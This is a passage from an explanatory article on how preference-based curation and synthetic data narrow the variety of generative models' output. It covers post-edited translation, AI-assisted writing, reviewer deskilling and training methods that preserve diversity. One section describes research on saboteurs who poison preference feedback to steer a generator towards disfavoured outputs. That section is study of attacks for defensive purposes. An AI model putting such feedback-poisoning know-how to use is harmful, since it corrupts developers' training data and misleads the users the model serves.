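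The share of brisk emails depends heavily on how much human data the shop uses. It settles at about 55% if half of each round's data is human, at 79% if 10% is, and at about 97.5% if 1% is. So although 1% human data is enough to prevent a runaway collapse when nobody selects the output, it does very little to counter a mild preference applied in every round.

Human data guarantees a minimum frequency for everything it contains. If two thirds of the data is human, any kind of email stays at least two thirds as common as it is in the human sample, however much people dislike it. With 1% human data, that minimum falls to a hundredth of its frequency in the human sample.

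### How far can the model drift?

Ferbach and colleagues give a general limit that holds for any preferences. Let λ be the ratio of selected to human data, which is 0.5 when two thirds is human. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

KL(p_t ‖ p_human) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The condition requires the selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, which means less than a quarter with Midjourney's four pictures. Above that level the formula gives no limit, although the guaranteed minimum from the human data still applies.

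In the shop's case, with pairs and λ at 0.5, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69. The actual divergence at 52.5% brisk is only about 0.001. The limit is much higher because it covers even the most extreme tastes, and the shop's customers have only a mild preference.

### The airplanes take over

To test the theory, the researchers trained an image generator on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, the generator made 50,000 new images, and a program that recognises the ten classes, instead of a person, chose 2,500 to keep for training.

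In one experiment, the program that selected images favoured those it classified as probably airplanes. Within ten rounds, the generator was making almost nothing else. The theory predicts this result when selection favours a single kind of output.

In another experiment, the program favoured images that it could classify with confidence, whatever the class. Some classes are easier to recognise than others, so the mix of classes became more and more uneven over 20 rounds. Meanwhile, the individual images scored higher on a standard measure of realism. Olmo 3's stories similarly got better individually but less varied as a set.

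The researchers then repeated the confidence experiment, mixing in two real photographs for every selected image. The ten classes stayed about equally common. Average confidence still rose before levelling off, so the human data didn't cancel the benefit of selection, at least in this test.

### When people want different things

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, asked what happens if two groups with different tastes take turns choosing. One group makes a share q of the picks and the other makes the rest, so that

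p_next(x) = p(x) · (q · H₁(x) + (1 − q) · H₂(x))

where H₁ and H₂ are the factors for the two groups' tastes. They proved that this loop can keep two clusters of outputs alive indefinitely, one around each group's favourites, without any human data. If the tastes are far enough apart, the first cluster's share approaches q. This also maximises a weighted version of the Nash bargaining product, a standard formula from game theory for a fair compromise between parties who want different things.

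The proof assumes that each person chooses from a very large number of outputs, that the two clusters don't overlap, that the starting model already produces both, and that outputs outside them make up a smaller share in every round. Each group must also clearly prefer its own cluster. If group 1 also quite likes group 2's favourites, its picks strengthen group 2's cluster, which the researchers call leakage. With q at 0.6 and a leakage factor of 0.1 on both sides, their formula puts the first cluster's final share between 56% and 67%.

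The assumption about large numbers matters most for ordinary feedback, which usually compares two answers. Suppose 60% of customers always pick a brisk email if they can, and 40% always pick a warm one. With many drafts, both groups nearly always find what they want, and the model settles at 60% brisk. With four drafts it settles at about 68%, and with three at 80%. With two drafts, the brisk share follows the same formula as before, p + 0.2p(1 − p), and warm emails eventually disappear. Two groups with opposite tastes then affect the loop the same way as one group with a mild preference, because a customer who gets two brisk drafts can't choose a warm one.

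Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several judges, each favouring a different class. Their measure of variety can be expressed as an effective number of classes, out of ten. With a single judge, this number fell to 1.0. Two judges who made equal numbers of picks kept it at 3.0, and five kept it at 5.4, with more realistic images as well.

Minority preferences fared much worse. When two judges split the picks 70 to 30, the effective number of classes was again about 1.0, so the smaller side's favourites had almost vanished. In the theory's ideal case, they would have kept about 30% of the output. The limited number of images in each choice may partly explain this, as it did for the shop's warm emails.

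The team also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one judge who wanted shorter texts and one who wanted longer ones. Text lengths stayed more varied the further apart the two targets were. In a simpler test on artificial data, the model settled on a compromise between the two targets once they were close together. Strong disagreement between judges therefore preserves variety better than slight disagreement.

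### When someone wants to spoil the result

A company could also pay people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's service. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added such saboteurs to the loop. They proved that the average reward still rises if saboteurs tend to favour outputs that genuine users also like. This guarantee no longer holds if the two groups have opposite preferences.

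Careless raters do less damage than saboteurs. If a fifth of the shop's raters choose at random, brisk emails win 58% of the mixed pairs instead of 60%, and the loop still moves towards brisk emails, but a little more slowly. If one rater in six always picks the warm email, the two styles win equally often, and any more saboteurs will push the model towards warm emails. A few saboteurs can cancel out a mild majority preference because they never vote the other way.

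In the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, users preferred the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. An attack that changed a chosen 20% of the preferences made the generator produce mostly images from the least preferred classes. Changing a random 20% did much less harm, and the model still made a reasonable number of airplanes and cars.

Adding real photographs brought the classes back towards their original proportions, but not towards what users wanted. Human data can protect variety from an attack, but it doesn't contain the preferences that the attack removed from the feedback. The experiments gave the attacker some advantages, such as knowing what share of the false picks would enter the training data.

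### When models learn from each other's picks

A model trained on web data also learns from output that other companies' models wrote and other people selected. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's output. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. But more human selection for one model doesn't always bring that model closer to what its users want.

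Their clearest test used two image generators, one whose users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool colours. Each model trained on half real and half selected images. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model another 2,000 selected images per round, which raised the selected share of its data to 60%. The extra selection helped when no more than 30% of the model-made images in its data came from the other generator. In a setting with a larger share, it made the colours worse for the model's own users.

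This happened because much of the extra "human selection" reflected the other users' taste. A shop that trains a model on all published customer emails would have the same problem if its own customers liked brisk emails and most other shops' customers liked warm ones. In a more abstract model, though, the researchers also found cases where the immediate effect of selection was to move both models in the right direction, but repeated exchange between them still left one worse off.

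Ordinary tests can miss this kind of influence. The team took two small language models, one meant for summarising long articles and the other for rewording short texts, and trained each only on text from the other's area. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but it behaved differently on the other model's kind of text. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests. The experiments show that selection can backfire, but not how often it does on the real web.

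### Llama 2 loses its rhymes

Meta ran a similar loop when it developed Llama 2. For each request, the largest model wrote several answers, a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the best one, and the next version learned to imitate the picks. At first, each version learned only from the previous version's answers.

The method kept improving the model overall, but some abilities got worse. For example, the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta says this improved performance considerably, but it published no figures.

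Meta attributed this to forgetting, meaning that training on new material had damaged an ability the model already had. The loop's mathematics suggests how this could happen. If poems are rare among the requests, or if the reward model gives little credit for rhyme, nothing in the selected data protects the ability. The older samples helped even though a model had written them too. They were written while the model still had the ability, so they could serve part of the purpose that human data serves in the theory, but they couldn't have restored anything the first version had already lost.

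### How close is the theory to real training?

The formulas assume that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly. Real models generalise to emails that nobody has picked. They also learn from limited samples, so the random losses that Shumailov's team described add to the losses from selection.

In practice, developers rarely build each model directly on the one before. Meta went back to the same base model for every new version of Llama 2, so changes could carry over between versions only through the training data and the judgements. Restarting from a base model trained mostly on human text limits the drift, even if the post-training data contains no human-written answers.

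The theory's predictions are also stated in rounds, and what counts as a round varies widely. If each round is a new generation of models trained on a fresh copy of the web, ten rounds could take many years. Cursor's coding model goes through ten rounds in about two days, but each update changes the model far less than fully retraining it on the selected outputs would, and engineers can change the reward between rounds.

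People's tastes probably aren't fixed either. A customer who likes brisk emails today may tire of them once every shop sends them, and her choices would then lead later models to write warmer ones. None of the formulas includes this change in taste, which would slow the narrowing as long as the model still wrote some warm emails for her to pick.

A developer who trains on web pages will be least certain about the human share of the data. Many newer pages show signs of AI authorship, so text that looks human-written may not be. Suppose the developer believes that two thirds of the data is human-written, but a third of that portion is selected output from the same loop. The true human share is then 44%, and the share of brisk emails settles at 56% instead of 52.5%. The difference is small when the preference is mild and people choose between two drafts, but it grows as the preference gets stronger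 or people choose from more drafts.

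## What happens to people's own work when they mostly correct AI output?

Much of the text that developers can't classify as human or machine-made is a model's draft that a person has corrected. Correcting usually removes mistakes, but the result tends to be more like the draft than the person's own writing would have been. Different people's corrections of the same draft also resemble one another. How much variety a corrected draft adds depends mainly on how much the person changes, but also on whether people who correct drafts all day still notice the mistakes. The evidence on that second point is limited and mixed.

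### Translators and machine drafts

Translators were correcting machine drafts long before ChatGPT. They call it post-editing, and companies use it because it is usually faster than translating from scratch. Researchers can see what difference the draft makes by comparing a post-edited translation with one that another translator made from the same original without a draft.

By 2019, many studies had counted the mistakes in post-edited translations, which are machine translations corrected by people, and found them as good as translations written from scratch, or better. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked at vocabulary and style instead, using news texts and subtitles in five language combinations. He measured variety of vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Compared with translations written from scratch, this ratio was 1.2% to 4.8% lower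 in post-edited translations and 2.9% to 10.9% lower in raw machine output. For English subtitles translated into German, it was 10.9% lower in the raw output and 3.9% lower after post-editing, so the editors had restored almost two thirds of the missing variety.

The post-edited sentences were also mostly closer in length to the originals. Toral's explanation is that a machine tends to use the most common translation of a word, and a translator who has just read that translation is more likely to keep it.

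These differences are small, and some of the comparisons were uneven. For example, professionals post-edited the subtitles, but volunteers translated them from scratch. The machine translation systems were also much weaker than current language models.

The loss was clearer in literary translation. In *The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience*, Guerberof Arenas and Toral (2021) gave each of 88 Catalan readers one of three versions of an English story: a human translation made from scratch, a machine translation corrected by a human, or an uncorrected machine translation. The translation made from scratch scored highest for creativity and for how far it drew readers into the story. Dorst, Nas and Zeven (2026) report in *Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing* that expert reviewers in a second study by Guerberof Arenas and Toral agreed that the translations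 made from scratch were good, the machine translations were bad, and the corrected ones were neither good nor bad.

### Do better drafts help?

*Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with language models. Four professional translators worked on parts of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, from English into Italian. Each translated one part from scratch and post-edited drafts of three others, produced by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model trained further on literary translations. Two linguists marked the places in the original suited to an inventive solution and counted how many of them the translators had solved inventively. The creativity score is the share solved inventively, multiplied by an automatic rating of translation quality.

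| Starting point | Total time (minutes) | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 116 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 draft | 64 | 26.5% |
| Mistral draft | 87 | 24.9% |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 120 | 20.1% |

Four translators took 45% less time with GPT-4's drafts than with a blank page, and they showed no sign of being less creative. Their score was also one point higher with the drafts, but that difference means little with so few translators. GPT-3.5's drafts saved no time and came with a clearly lower score.

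A bad draft can also lead a translator to invent something. Atwood calls the cities in her novel "pleeblands", which Mistral translated as "le plebe", roughly "the plebs". The translator who corrected this changed it to "terre di plebelandia", while the one who worked from scratch invented "plebopoli".

Mistral's drafts did worse on another measure. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared the emotional vocabulary of the same post-edited texts with that of a human translation. Post-editing generally brought the texts closer to the human version, but with Mistral's drafts the translators used more emotional words that were weaker on average. The researchers suspect that the translators had to focus on errors before they could work on style. Since the same drafts looked harmless on the other measure, this is a reason not to rely on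 any single score from studies this small.

### Rich texts that resemble one another

A larger experiment shows why it matters whether researchers look at one translation or at many. In *Impact of translation workflows with and without MT on textual characteristics* (Daems, Ruffo and Macken, 2024), 23 professional literary translators put three very short American stories into Dutch. Each did one story in a word processor, one with conventional translation software and one by correcting a machine translation.

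The researchers expected the post-edited versions to have the poorest vocabulary, but for two of the three stories those versions had the richest. They then compared how often each translation used the most common words, a method scholars use to identify authors. Most of the post-edited versions clustered around the machine draft, but only one translation written in the word processor did. The published Dutch translation was never closest to a post-edited version. As with Olmo 3's stories, a reader could not have seen this similarity in any single translation.

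Macken gave an update on this work in a January 2026 talk, *Merging Art and Algorithms*. Post-editing cut the average time by 17%, but it was the fastest method for only 12 of the 23 translators. The post-edited versions contained more literal solutions than the others, even though the translators had removed some of those in the draft. Macken considers it clear that older neural translation systems make language more uniform, but less clear that language models do. Language models translate less literally, so correcting their drafts may leave fewer literal solutions in the final text.

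### Six people correct a spy novel

Dorst and her colleagues studied the individual decisions of six young professional translators, who edited Dutch drafts of three passages from a spy novel, 798 words in all. The drafts came from Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT. The passages contained 69 metaphors, and each translator changed between 36% and 59% of them. The number of edits over the whole text ranged from 144 to 389 and depended more on the translator and the passage than on which system had written the draft.

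All six translators changed the same metaphor in only a few cases, typically where every system had translated a phrase word for word and produced something no Dutch speaker would say. Their replacements then differed considerably. Translators can therefore come up with their own ideas when a mistake is obvious, but several of them are likely to keep a phrase that is passable. The six also said that post-editing was more work than translating from scratch would have been.

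How much translators edit also depends on the language. In *DivEMT* (2022), which compared post-editing from English into six languages, translators changed Ukrainian drafts the most and Dutch and Italian drafts the least. The recent literary studies used Dutch and Italian, so translators into other languages may use more of their own wording.

### Are corrected drafts as good for training?

A direct test would be to train two copies of a translation system on the same originals, one with fresh human translations and the other with machine drafts that people corrected, and compare the accuracy and variety of their translations. No one seems to have published such a test.

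Corrected drafts are useful for training. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a loop in which a translator corrects part of a text, the system trains on the corrections, and its draft of the next part is better. Correcting drafts also gives a developer more text for the same money. At the speeds that Castaldo and colleagues measured, a translator correcting GPT-4's drafts could produce about 1.8 times as much text as one translating from scratch. Earlier research cited in *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that translators also make fewer mistakes when they correct a draft. Corrected drafts might therefore be better for a developer who mainly wants accurate translations, while fresh translations might be better for one who wants the full range of a language's vocabulary. This is an inference from the texts, not a training result.

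Some developers have already replaced human editors with AI. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a translation model from Cohere, explains that human corrections are scarce and hard to collect in bulk. Cohere instead has one system write a draft and a stronger language model correct it, then uses the results for training.

Models edit differently from people, though. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that people who revised human translations changed 52% of the segments, while language models changed 87% to 99%. The models tended to leave overly literal passages alone and rewrite the freer ones. People were more likely to change the literal passages, although the correlation was tiny (0.03). Cohere's model corrects machine drafts, which contain fewer free passages, so it may do less damage. But a model that edits human writing this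 heavily could remove much of the free phrasing that made the writing worth collecting.

### Writing with an assistant

A translator has to follow an original, which limits how much two translations of the same text can differ. Writers who start with only a topic have more freedom, so their work has more variety to lose.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on this, by Padmakumar and He. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human feedback. Essays by different people who used InstructGPT were more alike, in both wording and content, than essays in the other two groups. One would expect this if post-training narrows a model's suggestions and writers accept some of them.

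Doshi and Hauser gave some writers access to story ideas from a model. Those writers' stories were individually better but more similar to one another, according to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern when people brainstormed with ChatGPT. Each person had more ideas and felt more productive, but different people's ideas overlapped more because the model had suggested similar things to them.

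Larger and newer studies have found similar effects. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models left the core content intact but made the writing simpler and more uniform. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a comparison of growing collections of texts, in which each additional model-written text contributed less new content than each additional human-written one. Changing the prompts or the randomness settings did not eliminate the difference. The same paper cites evidence that AI assistants steer people towards opinions the model expresses and make culturally distinct writing less distinct.

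The size of these effects is uncertain. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* concludes that controlled studies support only part of the claim that AI makes writing uniform. Many researchers measure similarity with embeddings, and a November 2026 critique states the problem with this method in its title, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. If an assistant leads everyone to write essays of about the same length, the essays may score as more alike than their ideas are.

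The researchers choose the topics in these experiments, which also leaves out the variety that people's own requests bring. Outside the laboratory, one person asks for help with a eulogy and another with a complaint about a parking fine, and each supplies names, facts and aims that the model could not have guessed. These details add new material to the data, though two complaints about parking fines may still sound the same.

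### Do reviewers keep their skill?

People who seldom write may gradually lose the ability to notice what is missing from a draft. There seems to be no study of this in people who rate or correct text for a living. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

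In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopies on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648.

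The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

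A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
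|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had become significantly better or worse by the end. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

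Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the system, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Training with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

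Like the Polish doctors, people who correct a model's drafts every day keep access to the model. But spotting a polyp is a quick visual task, unlike knowing that a contract lacks a clause, so we can infer little from the colonoscopy results about how fast that kind of knowledge would fade. Skill alone also doesn't guarantee good feedback, since persuasive answers misled even the experienced readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

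### When the annotator asks a model

Some of the people whom developers and researchers pay for human answers get them from a model. The usual estimate, from 2023, is that 30% to 40% of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, use language models when a task requires writing. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) still relies on that estimate. Researchers can reduce the problem, but not end it, by disabling copying and pasting, showing the instructions as an image or asking people not to use AI. Schaeffer and colleagues' abandoned pilot on metaphors for time suggests that the problem was still serious in 2026.

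The estimate doesn't cover preference comparisons. Clicking on the better of two drafts takes little effort, so annotators have less reason to use a model, but a developer would also find it harder to tell if they did. If 35% of annotators passed on a model's choice and a developer took the majority vote of three, at least two of the votes would come from a model in 28% of comparisons. If those annotators all used the same model, its choice would usually determine the result.

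Crowd workers who secretly use a model to label texts might seem more reliable than honest ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers classified texts with copying and pasting disabled, and they agreed less with other human coders than language models did. If workers secretly used a model, the developer would lose the independent judgement they pay people for, and the model's biases would enter the data labelled as human feedback.

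### Does a corrected draft count as human writing?

A rough calculation suggests that two people's corrected versions of the same draft will be much more alike if they edit lightly. Dorst's translators changed 43% of the metaphors on average. If two people each keep a given phrase the other 57% of the time, independently, both will keep it 32% of the time. Suppose that two people writing from scratch would choose the same wording 10% of the time, and that two people who both replace a phrase would choose the same replacement equally often. The corrected versions will then match in about 34% of places, more than three times as often as two versions written from scratch. The match rises to 81% if each person changes only 10% of the phrases, and falls to about 10%, the same as for versions written from scratch, if each changes 80%.

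When people correct AI drafts, they tend to object to the same bad phrases and keep the same acceptable ones, which makes the corrected versions more alike. As drafts improve, people will also find less to object to. Typical corrected drafts therefore contain less human variety than text people write themselves, and that variety is likely to shrink further even if everyone corrects conscientiously.

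However, the amount a person edits is a poor guide to how much new information they add. The shop employee's few words about keeping the lamp add the shop's policy to the data, but a model trained on her corrected email will also learn the greeting, apology and sentence rhythm that the AI wrote and she left unchanged. Her edited draft is as good a source of facts and corrections as an email she had written herself, but it is hardly a human source of style.

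## Can feedback be gathered and used so that variety survives?

Feedback can be gathered and used in ways that preserve much of the variety, usually with some loss of quality. Developers can show annotators drafts that really differ, and they can change the training objective so that it no longer favours whatever the model already writes most. Both approaches have worked in tests, but mostly on small models, or with a program or another model in place of human raters. On large commercial models, changing the prompt has the best evidence, and it recovers much of the lost variety without retraining. No remedy can show a model how people write when they start from scratch, so people still have to supply those examples.

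### Drafts that really differ

Annotators often have no real choice between the drafts they compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday requests, such as for travel tips. The researchers picked answers that expressed different values, for example religious tradition versus secular reason, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular reason and self-expression, and their answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people.

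Developers usually have a model write up to four drafts independently and ask an annotator to choose one. On average, only 15% of such sets contained an answer with traditional values, so annotators could not have chosen one in the other 85%. If every draft were equally likely to express traditional values, the chance would be about 4% per draft, and a developer would need 23 independent drafts for a 60% chance of including one that did.

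The researchers reached 60% with only four drafts by having one model write them together and instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. A higher randomness setting didn't reliably help, since more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

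Negatively correlated drafts also made minority values easier to teach. The researchers trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to favour each value in turn. After training on ordinary drafts, the models expressed the value better than the original models only about half the time, even when the drafts came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated drafts from a single model, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

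In these tests, GPT-4o both chose the preferred drafts and graded the results, so we don't know how well human choices would have worked. A model can also learn a value without keeping variety, for example by giving the same traditional answer every time. Still, the data has to record a taste for any training method to preserve it.

### Recording disagreement

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used negatively correlated drafts to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had only 115 annotators. Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English.

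For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same drafts. When only one person judges each pair, as is usual, a developer can't tell whether a draft lost narrowly or almost everyone disliked it. But ten people still give a rough estimate. If 60% of the public prefers brisk emails, the share of a ten-person panel that prefers them will typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points, so a developer has to combine many requests to estimate the split well. A panel of ten also costs ten times as much per pair as a single annotator, and these annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour.

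Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Such explanations could help developers tell errors from differences in taste, which a single score can't do. Developers would have reason to remove a kind of answer if an annotator wrote "the other reply gets the refund date wrong," but to keep both if the annotator wrote only "this one sounds friendlier."

Even when feedback records disagreement perfectly, ordinary training at typical settings turns a 60 to 40 split in preferences into a 98 to 2 split in what the model writes. Preserving the original split requires a different training objective.

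### A separate setting for variety

The KL penalty does two jobs at once, as this identity shows:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the model spreads its output over more of them. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

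maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here α sets how much variety is worth, and β how closely the model should stick to its starting point. If the two are equal, this is ordinary RLHF. When a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, the best solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

With α at 1, the model's answers follow the raters' split, with some influence from the starting model. Ordinary RLHF with β at 1 also stops exaggerating the majority's taste, but it keeps the model close to how it wrote before. If the shop's starting model writes brisk emails 90% of the time and 60% of raters prefer them, ordinary RLHF with β at 1 makes 93% of the emails brisk. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, 65% are brisk.

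The separate setting still doesn't distinguish differences in taste from errors. The table shows the formula's results, with β at 0.1, for two choices in which both options start out equally likely. In the first, 60% of raters prefer brisk emails to warm ones, and in the second, 90% prefer a correct refund policy to an invented one.

| α | Brisk emails | Emails with the invented policy |
|---|---|---|
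| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1 in 82 |
| 1 | 60% | 1 in 10 |

No shop would accept the last row, but 0.2 looks attractive because it keeps a fair number of warm emails and almost no invented policies. Slocum and colleagues also got their best results between the two extremes.

They trained a Mistral model with the split penalty on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and compared it with a DPO model at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature, the usual randomness setting, flattens the probabilities of each next token. A long answer then has many chances to go wrong, and at high settings the text turns into gibberish. The split penalty instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so the best answers stay the most likely.

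Slocum and colleagues plotted three measures of quality against three of variety. The split penalty gave a better trade-off than higher temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six of them. Quality still fell as they increased variety, though the answers never became mostly nonsense.

They also trained a model on preferences labelled by AI and gave it 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. More variety helped on the hardest grade-school problems, where the obvious approach usually failed, and the model did 10% better than one trained with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the obvious approach usually worked and more variety hurt.

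### Rewarding answers that are good but rare

Developers can also keep the DPO formula and change which pairs they train on. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring of several answers with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead groups all the answers with scores near the top and all those with scores near the bottom, then uses the rarest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the most common answer in the bottom group as the rejected one.

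A setting called ρ determines how close to the top score an answer must be to qualify as the preferred one. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any answer scoring at least 7 qualifies. At the shop, a warm email scoring 8 could then be preferred over yet another brisk one scoring 10. The developer can measure rarity by how unlikely the model was to write the answer, or by how rarely the answer's words appear in the other answers.

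The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, and it named more than one in ten of them Astrid. They measured variety as the number of different first names, cities and jobs divided by the number of valid answers. The average was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO on answers generated during training, and 54% after the best version of the new method. The only quality test in training was a rule that checked the format.

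In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the new method produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, but a reward model scored its lists 6.4% lower. The gain in variety was much smaller when the original Llama model wrote stories from the lists. Stories based on the new method's lists had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their average score was slightly below that of the untrained model's stories. A reward model's scores don't show whether readers would notice the difference.

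Sinha and colleagues change the reward to remove the advantage of answers that are already common. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of attempts that reached the same answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and 12 of 16 attempts reach a common correct answer while one reaches a rare one. After scaling, each of the 12 gets 1.33 points and the rare one gets 16, so both answers receive 16 points in total. In theory, the model ends up giving each answer in proportion to its reward. The researchers cap the multiplier in practice, because a very rare answer could otherwise make training unstable.

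They tested this on three kinds of small puzzles for which they had complete lists of valid answers.

| Puzzle | Valid answers found after ordinary training | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what causes what | 16% | 44% |
| Rebuilding a 3D shape from its top view | 32% | 90% |
| Finding a logical rule that fits the data | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, but the result on the first puzzle ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the cap and the number of attempts per group. The method also helped a small chemistry model find 1,580 different molecules above a demanding quality threshold, compared with 418 with the standard approach.

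Inverse probability scaling would be hard to use with human feedback on emails. The method needs a program to count identical answers, but no two emails are identical, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same reply. Preference scores also have no natural zero, so their ratios are arbitrary. Scoring two emails 1 and 2 expresses the same preference as scoring them 11 and 12, but the method would split the output between them very differently. It is better suited to tasks where a wrong answer earns zero.

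A bonus for unlikely answers can also reward unlikely mistakes. Gai and colleagues found that a general bonus of this kind helped on number puzzles with many solutions but hurt on a set of mathematics problems with few. They therefore give it only to correct answers, whose reward becomes

r − γ · log π_ref(y|x)

where γ sets the size of the bonus. In the exact solution, this raises the correct answers' starting probabilities to the power 1 − γ/β. If one correct method starts out ten times as common as another and γ is half of β, the gap shrinks to about three times. Models with up to 8 billion parameters improved both on the first attempt and over many attempts.

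Raters' taste for typical text has the opposite effect, because it makes the exponent larger than 1. A bonus of the right size could in principle cancel that effect. But a developer who wants to apply this to emails first needs raters to judge which emails are good.

### Learning from people's own answers again

Simply training a model to imitate examples can also restore variety if the examples come from people. Skobelev and colleagues show why the number of examples matters. Suppose people split evenly between two options, and a developer trains several models on small samples of their answers. Half the models favour one option 60 to 40, and half favour the other. The models' average is still an even split, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for people. Random errors in fitting the data therefore reduce variety, while a starting model that spreads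 its answers too evenly can increase it. With enough examples, both errors shrink.

On the social surveys, each model needed about 3,000 human answers before it stayed within 10% of the human level of variety. Training on fewer answers could move a model away from that level. One Qwen model started close to it, but after a little training on one survey it repeated itself 2.2 times as often as people did, and it recovered only with more data. On programming problems, training on human-written programs moved all four models closer to the human level, whether they had started too varied or too uniform.

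The survey questions had a short list of possible answers, so 3,000 examples may be far too few for emails or stories. A model can also match the variety of people's answers while getting their opinions wrong. If people split 50, 30 and 20 percent over three options and a model splits 20, 30 and 50, its answers match each other exactly as often as people's do.

These results give developers a reason to keep collecting human-written work. A model trained by imitation writes with roughly the variety of its examples, so it needs examples written by people to reach human-level variety. Preference comparisons can't replace those examples. When a person picks a brisk email over a warm one, her choice doesn't show how often she would write each kind, or whether she would have written something else entirely. Lightly corrected model drafts can't replace them either, because they keep most of the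 model's wording.

At ten minutes each, 3,000 emails would take the shop's staff 500 hours to write. The shop could reuse the emails to train later models, but their quality would vary, as did the quality of what Meta's annotators wrote. Further preference training would again reduce the variety of the model's writing unless the developer kept human examples in the training data or changed the training objective.

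### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety from a model that has already lost it. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for typical text, propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model that favours typical answers will give the most typical joke when asked for one, but will give a range of jokes when asked for a range, because that is the most typical response to such a request.

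For example, models asked to name one US state at a time kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

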